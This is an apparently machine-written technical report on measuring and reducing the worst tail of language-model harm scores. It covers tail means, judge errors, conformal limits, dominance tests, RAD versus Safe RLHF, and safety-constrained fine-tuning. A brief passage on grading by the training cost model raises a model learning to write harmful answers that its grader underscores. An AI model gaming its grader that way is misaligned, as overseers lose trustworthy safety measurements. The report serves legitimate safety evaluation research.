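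The swap between neighbours Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may well be noise. To get the intervals in the table, Abhishek and colleagues drew 901 prompts with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the results each time. The intervals imply standard errors of about 0.17 and 0.24 for the two tail means. If the two errors are independent, the gap of 0.28 is about one standard error of the difference. Using the same prompts for both models could make the comparison more precise, but it doesn't seem to help much here. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interval for the paired difference is about as wide as it would be with independent samples.

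gpt-oss-120b ranks seventh and DeepSeek Chat eighth on both the mean and the tail mean, and the interval for the difference between their tail means (−0.23 to 1.25) includes zero. Abhishek and colleagues nevertheless present them as another pair for which comparing tails instead of means changes the decision.

The interval for the tail difference excludes zero in 44 of the 55 pairs of models. The models in the upper middle of the table are hard to tell apart. With 45 prompts in the tail, two of them have to differ by about 0.6 to 0.8, or a sixth to a fifth of their tail mean, before the interval excludes zero. A developer testing a mitigation on one model might be able to detect a somewhat smaller difference, because the versions with and without the mitigation would probably fail on many of the same prompts.

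The scores for each kind of harm support the claim better. Unreliability has a higher mean than bias in all eleven models, but bias has the higher tail mean in nine of them. The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, where bias has the lowest mean of the four harms (0.021) but the highest tail mean (0.389). A developer who looked at the worst answers instead of the averages would start with bias rather than factual reliability.

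Even this result depends on how Abhishek and colleagues built the scores. They multiply the bias score by up to 1.5 when the bias is explicit or affects people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, but the other three scores have no such multiplier. Dividing 0.389 by 1.5 gives about 0.26, which would be the lowest of Claude Sonnet 4.5's tail means.

This does not show that averages are good enough for judging mitigations. Models from different developers differ in almost everything, so a model with worse typical answers tends to have worse extreme answers too. But a mitigation aimed at severe answers may change little else, as in the example with 1,000 outputs in each arm.

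### Stretching the harm scale

The last column of the table shows how much the tail means depend on the scale. On the original scale, the tail means of the ten riskier models lie between 0.96 and 1. On the logarithmic scale, they range from 3.5 to 8.4. Each model's worst 45 prompts are the same on both scales, because the logarithm keeps answers in the same order. But the ranking of the models changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a worse tail than Qwen3 235B on the original scale (0.971 against 0.967) but a better one on the logarithmic scale (3.87 against 3.90).

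The tail means also depend on a very small constant. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so Abhishek and colleagues add one millionth before taking it, which caps each kind of harm's contribution at 13.8. With a constant of one thousandth, the cap would be 6.9. If one answer's bias score rose from 0.99 to 1, its contribution would jump from 4.6 to 13.8. That alone would raise the model's tail mean by 0.2, which is most of the gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

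The stretching may also explain why means and tail means agree so well, because it already gives the worst answers extra weight in the mean. If we average H instead, DeepSeek Chat looks worse than Mistral Large (0.434 against 0.413), though Mistral Large has the higher tail mean of L. This is a second disagreement between mean and tail, but the interval for the tail difference again includes zero.

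A change of scale can break second-order dominance, as compressing the top of the scale did in the earlier example, but it doesn't affect first-order dominance. A change that stretches the top, as L does, preserves second-order dominance, because an evaluator who is risk-averse on the stretched scale is also risk-averse on the original one. A developer can therefore test for second-order dominance on the most compressed scale that anyone would seriously defend. If the mitigation passes on that scale, it also passes on every scale that stretches the top further.

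The formula for H may also count one flaw several times, because the scores for the four kinds of harm are strongly correlated, with an average correlation between 0.64 and 0.89 depending on the model. Abhishek and colleagues reply that the correlations fall to between 0.01 and 0.48 among the worst 5% of answers. But selecting answers by their total score lowers the correlations by itself, because an answer with a low score for bias gets into the worst 5% only if its other scores are high.

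### Judge errors in the tail

A tail mean averages the highest scores, which include the judge's largest overestimates. In the example with 1,000 outputs, suppose the judge mistakenly gives a 90 to ten of the 900 ordinary outputs in each arm, an error rate of about 1%. The worst 1% then averages 90 in both arms, and the measured effect on it shrinks from −50 to zero. The difference in means hardly changes (−0.055 instead of −0.050), because the errors in the two arms cancel.

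Judges can be much less accurate than that. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that take audio input, compares a safety judge's verdicts with human labels for 500 answers. The judge flagged 43 safe answers as unsafe and missed 3 unsafe ones, so nearly a fifth of the answers it flagged were safe. Many of the false alarms came from the answer's topic rather than what it said. If a mitigation made a model name the danger before declining to help, a judge like this could count those refusals as harmful and produce a false tail.

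These errors do not cancel, because they depend on how each version of the model writes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's answers become less accurate on those of other models and defences. It also finds no consistent relationship between a single judge's scores and human ratings. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognise violent content fairly well but are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The answers with the highest scores may therefore include too much violence and too little bad financial advice. If a developer trains a model against a judge and then evaluates it with the same judge, the model may also have learned what that judge overlooks.

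SHARP's three judges agree only moderately on which answers are worst. For any two judges and any one kind of harm, the average rank correlation lies between 0.46 and 0.70. The ranking of models is much steadier. Leaving out any one judge reverses the order of at most three of the 55 pairs of models, which is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on a single judge. However, judges can share errors, and Abhishek and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also among the models they ranked.

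Several methods correct for judge errors by having people label a sample of answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives a corrected estimate with confidence intervals. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of false alarms and misses into the estimate, and lets them differ between parts of the test set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that scores on a scale have similar problems to yes-or-no judgments, but the correction it studies works only for yes-or-no judgments. It adds that corrected estimates can become unstable when people label few answers. A developer could still apply such a correction to the tail by asking a yes-or-no question at each level of the scale, such as whether an answer's harm score should be at least 70. Combining the corrected shares of answers at or above each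 level gives a corrected tail mean.

Correcting the scores themselves is riskier. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested judge scores for five systems on 4,961 prompts. Confidence intervals from the raw scores never contained the true value. After they calibrated the scores on a small trusted sample, about 95% of the intervals did. That is a large improvement for averages, but if calibration replaces each judge score with the average human score for similar answers, it makes the tail look milder than it is. Suppose a judge gives ten answers the same score, but people would give five of them harm scores of 90 and the other five 10. Calibration gives all ten a score of 50. The mean of all ten is still right, but the mean of the worst five falls from 90 to 50.

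### Limits on the tail mean

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use human ratings to control the tail directly. Their method turns a machine score into a filter, as follows:

1. For each prompt in a calibration set, the model generates several answers, and people rate all of them for harm.
2. For each possible cutoff, the method keeps the answers whose machine score is below it and records the worst human rating among them. Raising the cutoff can only make this rating worse or leave it unchanged.
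3. It estimates the tail mean of these worst ratings across prompts and adds a margin for sampling error.
4. It chooses the highest cutoff at which the estimate plus the margin stays below a target, as long as every lower cutoff also meets the target.

In deployment, the model generates answers until one has a machine score below the cutoff. With a large calibration sample, the tail mean of human-rated harm stays below the target with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This guarantee holds even if the machine score predicts human ratings poorly, but the cutoff must then be stricter, which slows the system because the model has to generate more answers.

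Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B. They used the original version of Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, in place of human raters, and versions they had retrained on biased data as the machine score. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. The method kept the tail mean below the target for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts, and it needed fewer answers when the correlation was higher. The "human" scores had a heavier tail than the machine scores, so a developer relying on the machine scores alone would have overestimated the system's safety.

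The guarantee applies only to prompts like those in the calibration set. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) adapts the approach to prompts that arrive over time by adjusting the cutoff along the way. Its toxicity experiments include a stream in which highly toxic answers become steadily more common.

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, use similar reasoning to choose a system prompt. They score a model's answers under each candidate prompt and calculate an upper bound for every quantile of harm at once. They then average the bounds over the worst share of answers to get an upper bound on the tail mean. They reject every prompt whose tail-mean bound exceeds the limit and choose the most helpful of the rest.

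Their chatbot experiment used 20 candidate prompts and 3,500 user queries. It required a toxicity score of at most 0.05 at the 92.5th percentile, with 95% confidence. The prompt with the highest helpfulness score exceeded this limit on new queries, while the prompt their method chose stayed within it. At that percentile, the first prompt produced advice to put a bomb in a roller coaster, and the second produced a harmless answer about country music. The result is useful, but the limit applied to a quantile, not a tail mean, so it did not restrict how toxic the worst 7.5% of answers could be.

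A limit on the tail mean would have been harder to meet. With 3,500 queries and 95% confidence, the simplest way to bound all quantiles together, described by Chen and colleagues, gives no information about the top 2.3% of the distribution. The analyst has to assume the highest possible score there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bound on the worst-1% mean is then always 1, and the bound on the worst-5% mean is at least 0.46 even if every answer scored zero. Zollo and colleagues used a method that is tighter at the extremes. Chen and colleagues avoid most of the problem by estimating the chosen tail mean directly, but their guarantee is only approximate in small samples.

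Neither method measures a mitigation's effect. If the upper bound is 0.3 with one system prompt and 0.5 without it, both true tail means could still be 0.2. To show an improvement, a developer needs a confidence interval for the difference between the two tail means.

### Tests of almost dominance

Nitsure and colleagues used stochastic dominance to compare language models in 2023. Their test allows small violations, an idea the economists Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy introduced in 2002 as almost stochastic dominance. The test uses the violation ratio from the first section. If A(s) = s × T(s) is the harm accumulated in the worst share s, the ratio for the claim that model 1 is safer than model 0 is

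ε = ∫ max(A₁(s) − A₀(s), 0)² ds / ∫ (A₁(s) − A₀(s))² ds, with s running from 0 to 1

The analyst chooses a threshold, and the null hypothesis is that the true ratio lies above it. To estimate the standard error, Nitsure and colleagues resample each model's scores with replacement 1,000 times and recalculate the ratio each time. At the 5% level, they conclude that model 1 almost dominates model 2 if the ratio is at least 1.645 standard errors below the threshold. When they compare many models, they divide the 5% by the number of pairs and rank the models by how many comparisons each one wins.

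The choice of threshold is arbitrary, and Nitsure and colleagues tried 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) describes the alternative of reporting the smallest threshold at which almost dominance holds. Nitsure and colleagues also propose a relative test with no threshold, which ranks models by their average violation ratio against all the others. With only two models, this is the same as using a threshold of 0.5, so a developer comparing a model with and without a mitigation would learn only which version has the smaller violations. That is a far weaker result than dominance.

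In their first experiment, Nitsure and colleagues ranked twelve models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic measures of quality. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure, but close to last by dominance. They explain that a win rate counts how often a model wins and ignores how badly it loses. The result is therefore a stronger argument against win rates than against average scores.

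The second experiment measured toxicity in about 200,000 completions from each of five models. On the full set of prompts, first- and second-order tests gave the same ranking, from least to most toxic: MPT 30B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. But scoring each completion together with its prompt moved Falcon from fourth place to second, so the ranking depended more on what text the classifier read than on whether the test was first- or second-order.

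To combine measures with different units, they replaced each score with its percentile among all the models' answers. This removes the arbitrary scale but also most of the information about severity. In the example with 1,000 outputs in each arm, the scores of 90 and 40 would all be in the top 1% of the pooled outputs, so the drop from 90 to 40 would look tiny.

### Why passing a test does not prove dominance

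The most common tests in economics take dominance as the null hypothesis and reject it if the largest violation in the data is too big to be due to chance. If the test doesn't reject, the data are compatible with dominance, but may also be compatible with violations of it. Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2016), in *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement*, call it "simply wrong" to treat such a result as a guarantee of dominance. *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) reports that some practitioners do so, for example to claim that an income distribution has improved.

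In safety testing, this mistake would reward small test sets, because a harmful mitigation is more likely to pass when the developer tests fewer outputs. For example, if a mitigation doubles the rate of severe outputs from 1% to 2% and the developer tests 20 outputs in each arm, there is a 55% chance that neither arm contains a severe output, in which case the test would provide no evidence of the problem.

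Making non-dominance the null hypothesis and trying to reject it does not solve the problem, as Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues explain. Any mitigated system that dominates can be changed so that one output in a billion is worse than anything the unmitigated system produces. The changed system no longer dominates, but a sample of 1,000 outputs will almost certainly look the same as before. A test that rarely finds dominance for the changed system must therefore rarely find it for the original. No test that is valid at the 5% level does better than declaring dominance at random 5% of the time.

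Statisticians have responded by testing weaker claims, such as dominance over a limited range. Economists often choose a range that leaves out the tails, which are what matter here, but a developer can choose one that keeps most of the tail, such as every worst share from 1% to 100%. The developer can claim dominance over that range if the CTATE is significantly below zero at every share in it. In the example, the mitigation lowers the overall mean by only 0.05, so the developer would need more than 110,000 outputs in each arm for an even chance of a significant result at the 100% share.

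We can also measure how far the data are from dominance, but the answer depends heavily on the measure. For first-order dominance, Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues favour the share of quantiles that got worse, which is 0.9 in the same example. Leshno and Levy's ratio weights each quantile by the size of the change and gives 0.47. The first-order version of the ratio used by Nitsure and colleagues squares the changes and gives 0.009. Only the share of quantiles doesn't depend on the harm scale, but for the same reason it counts half a point on an ordinary answer the same as 50 points on a severe one. For severe harm, the squared ratio seems closer to what a developer cares about, provided the scale is defensible.

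Tests with dominance as the null are still useful as alarms. The usual ones raise too many false alarms under continuous monitoring, but Arnold, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Betting on Bets*, designed one that an analyst can check after every new observation. For harm scores, it works like a series of bets against the claim that the mitigated system is safer. Each round compares one output from each system with a harm level. The bet wins if only the mitigated output exceeds that level, loses if only the unmitigated one does, and otherwise returns the stake. If the mitigated system does dominate, these bets make no money on average, and the chance that an initial $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 5%. An analyst can therefore reject dominance as soon as the total reaches $20. Spreading the money over many harm levels lets the test detect a problem at any of them. A developer could run the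 test by turning the mitigation off for a small random share of traffic, and withdraw the mitigation if the alarm sounds. The absence of an alarm, even over a long period, would not prove that the mitigation makes the worst answers safer.

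## Training a model to lower the tail of its harm scores

A developer can make a lower tail one of the goals of training, instead of measuring the tail of a finished model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues do this in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, with a method called RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance). The mitigation is a round of training, and every model answers the same test prompts. In the comparison most relevant to this report, the tail improved while the average got worse.

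### A limit on average harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm. The harm score, called the cost, is below zero for safe answers and above zero for unsafe ones.

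Ideally, no answer would cost more than zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the expected cost instead. Training maximises

E[reward] − λ × E[cost]

and the multiplier λ rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls once it doesn't. After three rounds, human labellers found harmful answers to 2.5% of the test prompts, down from 53%.

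A limit on the average harm score lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. For example, two answers with scores of −10 and +5 pass because their average is −2.5, even though the second is unsafe. In one experiment, they started with a model that already met the average limit but gave unsafe answers to nearly half its prompts. Further training under that limit did not make the model safer, but training that counted only the positive part of each score did. The average of that positive part is the expected excess over a threshold of zero, which is one of the simple penalties that make up second-order dominance.

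Other successors to Safe RLHF still limit the average cost. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin for sampling error and a final test on fresh prompts, because ordinary Safe RLHF can miss its limit. In a single trial, it met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates answers.

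### A constraint on the quantiles

RAD compares the quantiles of the trained model's costs, Q₁(u), with those of the model before this training, Q₀(u). It helps to add up the improvements and the deteriorations separately:

G = ∫ w(u) × max(Q₀(u) − Q₁(u), 0) du

D = ∫ w(u) × max(Q₁(u) − Q₀(u), 0) du

with u running from 0 to 1. The weights w(u) average 1 and determine how much each part of the distribution counts. RAD maximises helpfulness, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, on the condition that G is at least some chosen amount κ.

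The weights also determine which measure of risk the constraint targets. If every quantile has a weight of 1, their weighted average is the mean. A weight of 10 on the top tenth and zero elsewhere gives the worst-10% mean. Weights that rise gradually, such as 3u², give a measure between the two. In finance, these averages are called spectral risk measures if the weights never fall as harm rises. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) uses them in reinforcement learning more generally. Each spectral risk measure is a mixture of tail means at different shares, so second-order dominance implies that none of them gets worse. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach that lets developers ask for improvements at chosen quantiles.

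If ρ is the chosen measure, the two integrals give its change exactly:

ρ₀ − ρ₁ = G − D

Requiring G ≥ κ guarantees that the measure falls by at least κ − D, which is less than κ unless D is zero and can be negative. In the earlier example, the worst 10% consists of 100 outputs, ten scoring 90 and ninety scoring 10. If training lowers the ninety to 5 but raises the ten to 150, then with all the weight on the worst 10%, G is 4.5 and D is 6. The model would satisfy a requirement of κ = 4 even though its worst-10% mean had risen from 18 to 19.5.

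RAD puts no limit on D, so despite its name it does not strictly require dominance. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues write that D typically approaches zero as training converges, but they report only the difference G − D. The objective also does least to protect the guarantee when a quantile has become worse than the starting model's, because bringing it partway back adds nothing to G. A developer who wants the guarantee could put the requirement on G − D instead, which amounts to a limit on the tail mean when all the weight is on the worst tenth.

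### How the training works

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The language model generates two answers to each prompt, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. The program pools the costs, computes their quantiles and compares these with the starting model's.
3. It works out how much G would change if each quantile moved slightly.
4. Each answer earns a safety bonus for every quantile that its cost does not exceed, in proportion to the weight on that quantile and the result of step 3. Training then makes answers with a high total of helpfulness and bonus more likely.
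5. The multiplier on the safety bonus rises if G is below κ and falls if it is above.

The third step uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues had already used it to train language models towards first-order dominance. When the distributions are lists of single numbers, such as harm scores, the solution is to sort both lists and pair them off in order. RAD adds a smoothing term so that small changes in the harm scores do not cause sudden jumps in the result.

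The bonus in the fourth step suggests why a better tail might come with a worse average. With all the weight on the worst tenth, only quantiles from the 90th percentile upwards count towards the bonus. An answer below that percentile gets the full bonus whether its harm score is −5 or −15, so only helpfulness distinguishes the two. Under Safe RLHF, the answer with a score of −15 is better by 10λ. Unlike tail-weighted RAD, Safe RLHF therefore keeps pushing the scores of safe answers further below zero for as long as λ is positive.

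### Results against Safe RLHF

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions. They trained the reward and cost models on the *BeaverTails* dataset, which Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built from provocative questions, many of them meant to draw out harmful answers. More than half of its answers are unsafe, so the worst 10% here is much more harmful than the worst 10% of ordinary traffic. The starting model's average cost was about zero. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a matching limit of −10 on the average cost.

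They trained each version three times with different random seeds. The table compares seven sets of weights with Safe RLHF, whose share of safe answers was 0.93. Positive numbers in the last two columns mean lower cost than Safe RLHF, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across the three runs.

| Weights | Share judged safe | Reduction in average cost | Reduction in the weighted measure |
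|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (the mean) | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 7.9 ± 11.2 |
| Worst 10% only | 0.97 ± 0.00 | −12.5 ± 2.8 | 56.6 ± 10.4 |
| Around the 90th percentile | 0.88 ± 0.10 | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 |
| Rising linearly | 0.94 ± 0.03 | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 |
| Rising as u² | 0.96 ± 0.01 | −3.5 ± 6.3 | 9.5 ± 8.7 |
| Rising exponentially | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 8.2 ± 11.0 | 22.2 ± 10.0 |
| Wang (from insurance pricing) | 0.96 ± 0.00 | 5.7 ± 5.0 | 27.9 ± 15.0 |

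The worst-10% version has the clearest result. Its tail measure improved by 56.6, while its average harm score worsened by 12.5. There were only three runs, but the 95% intervals are roughly 31 to 82 for the tail improvement and 6 to 19 for the worsening of the average, so neither change looks like random variation between seeds.

The size of these numbers is harder to interpret, because Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues did not normalise the weights when they calculated them, so the 56.6 and the 12.5 could be in different units. The comparison with the starting model suggests that the units are the same. In that comparison, the worst-10% version reduced average cost by 126.8 and the tail measure by 139.8. If the weight on the worst tenth had been 1 instead of 10, the fall in that tenth alone would account for more than the whole fall in the average. Costs in the other 90% of the distribution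 would then have risen overall, which is hard to reconcile with a rise in the share of safe answers from 55% to 97%.

Both figures seem to be inflated by a common factor. Safe RLHF's average cost is 138.5 below the starting model's in these units, although its limit required a fall of only about 10. Adding up the gaps at many quantiles instead of averaging them would have this effect. The ratio of the two figures is therefore more informative than either one alone. The gain in the tail was about four and a half times the loss on the average.

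Besides having different constraints, Safe RLHF and RAD use different reinforcement learning algorithms. Safe RLHF's algorithm uses an extra network to predict future scores, while RAD's is simpler and has no such network. The equal-weights version of RAD is therefore a better control than Safe RLHF, because it targets the mean with RAD's own algorithm. Its share of safe answers was 0.92, so the tail weights probably explain the improvement to 0.97, although results varied a lot across the equal-weights runs.

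The gain came with a loss of helpfulness. When the reward model scored the answers, the worst-10% version's won less often than Safe RLHF's. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues consider this trade-off acceptable in fields such as medicine and law.

### Which average misses the gain

The whole increase in average cost comes from safe answers whose costs are less far below zero. Safe RLHF gave safe answers to 93% of prompts and the worst-10% version to 97%, so the 90% of answers with the lowest costs are safe in both cases. Since the worst 10% improved and the overall average got worse, the remaining 90% must have got worse.

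This probably doesn't make the model more harmful in any way that matters. Ji and colleagues' annotators ranked safe answers against each other as well as against unsafe ones, so the cost model learned to treat some safe answers as safer than others. But annotators agreed on only 61% of the harmlessness rankings, compared with 82% of the safe-or-unsafe labels. Dai and colleagues' training formula also always rewards the cost model for giving a safe answer an even lower cost. The formula treats costs as log-odds, so a cost of −5 means a 99.3% chance that the answer is safe, and a cost of −15 means a chance above 99.9999%. Hardly anyone would care about that difference, but lowering an answer's cost from −5 to −15 changes the average as much as lowering it from +10 to zero.

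Suppose two models each give 100 answers. The first gives 93 answers with a harm score of −15 and seven with a score of +10. The second gives 97 with a score of −12 and three with a score of +5.

| Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | −13.25 | −11.49 |
| Mean cost with safe answers counted as zero | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Share of unsafe answers | 7% | 3% |
| Worst-10% mean | 2.5 | −6.9 |

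Only the first row favours the first model. The second row is the average that Peng and colleagues use, and the third is the average of a score that is 1 for unsafe answers and 0 for safe ones. The experiment shows that the mean of the raw cost can hide an improvement in the tail. But a developer could have seen this improvement without any tail measure by counting unsafe answers, which fell from 7% to 3% in RAD's own results.

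The worst-10% version does not second-order dominate Safe RLHF on the raw cost scale, because its raw mean is worse. It might if all safe answers counted as zero.

The results also don't show that the most severe answers became milder. If the second model's three unsafe answers had harm scores of 20 each instead of 5, its worst-10% mean would be −2.4, still better than the first model's 2.5, even though those three answers would each score twice as high as any of the first model's. The worst 10% in the real experiment also contains many safe answers, about seven in ten for the tail-weighted model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues didn't measure a tail smaller than 10%, so the evidence is stronger for fewer unsafe answers than for less severe ones.

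### Grading by the model used in training

The same cost model trained the models and graded their answers, so the models may have learned to write harmful answers that it scores too low. Those answers would be missing from the measured tail. This risk is greater for a method that targets the highest costs, because moving a few answers across the cost model's boundary is enough to improve the result.

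The cost model's ordinary errors are also large compared with the effect. Ji and colleagues' cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe, so its error rate of about 4% is as large as the difference between 93% and 97%. Dai and colleagues trained new cost models for their second and third rounds, on answers from models that were already safer and on new attack prompts. These cost models were right only about 85% of the time, possibly because safe and unsafe answers are harder to tell apart once the obvious failures are gone.

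It is also unclear what a cost of zero means. Dai and colleagues' formula uses safety labels to make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues write that they followed the same procedure, but also that they used the standard formula for comparisons, which has no safety labels. The 2025 paper by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues explicitly leaves the labels out. Comparisons determine only the differences in cost between answers to the same prompt, so adding 20 to the cost of every answer to one prompt would leave the comparisons unchanged. If RAD's cost model learned from comparisons alone, a cost below zero need not mean that an answer is safe, and a tail that pools many prompts may partly reflect which prompts happened to get high costs.

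Two graders differed widely in Peng and colleagues' results. The cost model rated 90.6% of a Safe RLHF model's answers safe, and GPT-4 rated 51.2% safe. Most of the prompts were different, and GPT-4's were apparently harder or its standard stricter, because the starting model's share of safe answers also fell, from 44.0% to 23.7%. But that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the change of grader and prompts reduced the odds of a safe rating by about 60% for the starting model and by 89% for the Safe RLHF model.

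The choice of grader even changed one ranking. SACPO, a method that learns directly from people's comparisons instead of from a cost model's scores, ranked below Safe RLHF under the cost model (80.7% safe) but above it under GPT-4 (59.5%). But with a different starting model, Safe RLHF ranked higher under both graders. People also saw a large improvement in Dai and colleagues' human evaluation, which is a reason not to dismiss training against a cost model.

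The independent evidence for RAD comes from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests not used in training. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one. Against Safe RLHF, the worst-10% version won 28.6% of comparisons, tied 46.5% and lost 24.9%. Its 3.7-point lead is small compared with the variation between runs, as the win and loss rates had standard deviations of about 7 to 8 points. Both methods clearly beat the starting model, the worst-10% version in 72.9% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 68.1%. The version with weights rising as u² did better against Safe RLHF, winning 30.4% and losing 20.7%, with much less variation between runs. Putting more weight on high harm scores may therefore help on unfamiliar prompts, but there is little sign of this in the worst-10% version, which had the largest measured tail gain.

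HarmBench is a weak test of the tail, though, because a win rate counts every win equally. A refusal that is slightly more careful than the other model's refusal counts as much as a refusal where the other model gave working instructions for a weapon. A better test would have people, or a judge not used in training, rate the severity of every answer from both models to the same prompts. The developer could then compare the mean severity of each model's worst 10% and worst 1% of answers.

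## Fine-tuning that limits the frequency of severe answers

RAD and similar methods make a model safer, but later training can undo the gain. Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples of their own task. If some of those examples contain harmful answers, the model starts to give harmful answers elsewhere, and even harmless examples can weaken its refusals. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proposes fine-tuning with a limit on how many of the model's safe answers may become noticeably less likely. The mitigation is that limit, and the natural comparison is ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

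### The chance constraint

The method requires a set of safety examples, each a prompt paired with a safe answer. The model's loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the safe answer. Δ is the loss after fine-tuning minus the loss before, so a positive Δ means the safe answer has become less likely.

Many earlier defences control the average of Δ, which lets small improvements hide large deteriorations. If 95 examples improve by 0.1 and five worsen by 1.9, the average change is zero, although five safe answers have lost 85% of their probability. Entesari and Fazlyab use a chance constraint instead, meaning a cap on how often something may happen:

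share of safety examples with Δ > τ must be at most α

The paper uses τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, so at most 5% of the safe answers may lose more than about a tenth of their probability. The constraint depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed list of safe answers. It does not cap harm scores or use the model's actual outputs, so only testing can show whether it reduces harm.

A count is hard to train on, because it jumps when an example crosses the threshold and is flat everywhere else. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp, max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0), which is never lower than the count. If the average of the ramp stays below α, so does the true share. In the main experiments β is 10, and with τ at 0.1 the ramp simplifies to 10 × max(Δ, 0). The constraint used in training is therefore

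average of max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.005

This constraint limits the expected excess over zero, the kind of penalty that Peng and colleagues applied to harm scores. It accounts for how much examples worsen as well as how many do. The budget allows 5% of examples to worsen by 0.1, or 0.5% to worsen by 1.

Let L be the task loss and g the average of the ramp minus α, so that a positive g means a broken constraint. Each training step moves the model in the direction

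−∇L − λ∇g, with λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g·∇L) / ‖∇g‖²)

The first term is the ordinary update. The second is the smallest correction needed to satisfy the constraint, so it is zero when the ordinary update already does. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to the inverse of the learning rate, so each step is meant to remove the whole estimated violation. The estimate comes from only ten safety examples per step, so the method can still miss violations. The extra calculation roughly doubles the training time.

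### Frequency and severity

A true cap on frequency limits how often outputs exceed a threshold, but not by how much. Suppose a developer allows at most 1% of outputs to have a harm score above 50, and tests three models on 1,000 prompts each. Outputs not listed in the table all score 1.

| Model | Severe outputs | Meets the cap | Worst-1% mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten score 55 | yes | 55 |
| B | ten score 100 | yes | 100 |
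| C | eleven score 55 | no | 55 |

The cap accepts model B and rejects model C, though most people would prefer C. A limit of 50 on the worst-1% mean would reject all three. That limit is stricter than the cap, because if more than 1% of outputs scored above 50, the worst 1% would all score above 50, and their mean would too. A cap may still be easier to enforce and explain, and it makes sense when every output above the threshold is about equally bad.

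### The test on 700 harmful prompts

Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each of three open models (Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) on 5,000 safe answers from the *BeaverTails* dataset. They then fine-tuned the models on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic, and solving school mathematics problems. In the main test, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful.

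They then gave each model 700 harmful prompts held out of training. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, using the highest probability it assigned to any category of harm. The headline harm rate is the share of answers that score above 0.4.

The comparison included seven earlier defences, four of which are in the table. Vaccine hardens a model before fine-tuning, SafeGrad removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety, AsFT penalises updates that stray from a "safe" direction, and SafeLoRA patches the model after fine-tuning. The figures are for the smaller Qwen model on the sentiment task. They are averages over three runs, except in the first row, which shows a single model.

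| Model | Harm rate | 10th percentile | 50th | 75th | 90th | 95th | 99th | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 0.094 | 0.296 | 0.504 | 0.738 | 0.867 | 0.961 | 94.0% |
| No defence | 54.6% | 0.119 | 0.446 | 0.705 | 0.890 | 0.947 | 0.992 | 97.3% |
| Vaccine | 68.8% | 0.149 | 0.611 | 0.861 | 0.962 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 96.3% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 0.101 | 0.349 | 0.633 | 0.843 | 0.928 | 0.986 | 96.7% |
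| AsFT | 37.1% | 0.090 | 0.287 | 0.541 | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.965 | 95.2% |
| SafeLoRA | 36.3% | 0.099 | 0.298 | 0.500 | 0.721 | 0.840 | 0.970 | 95.2% |
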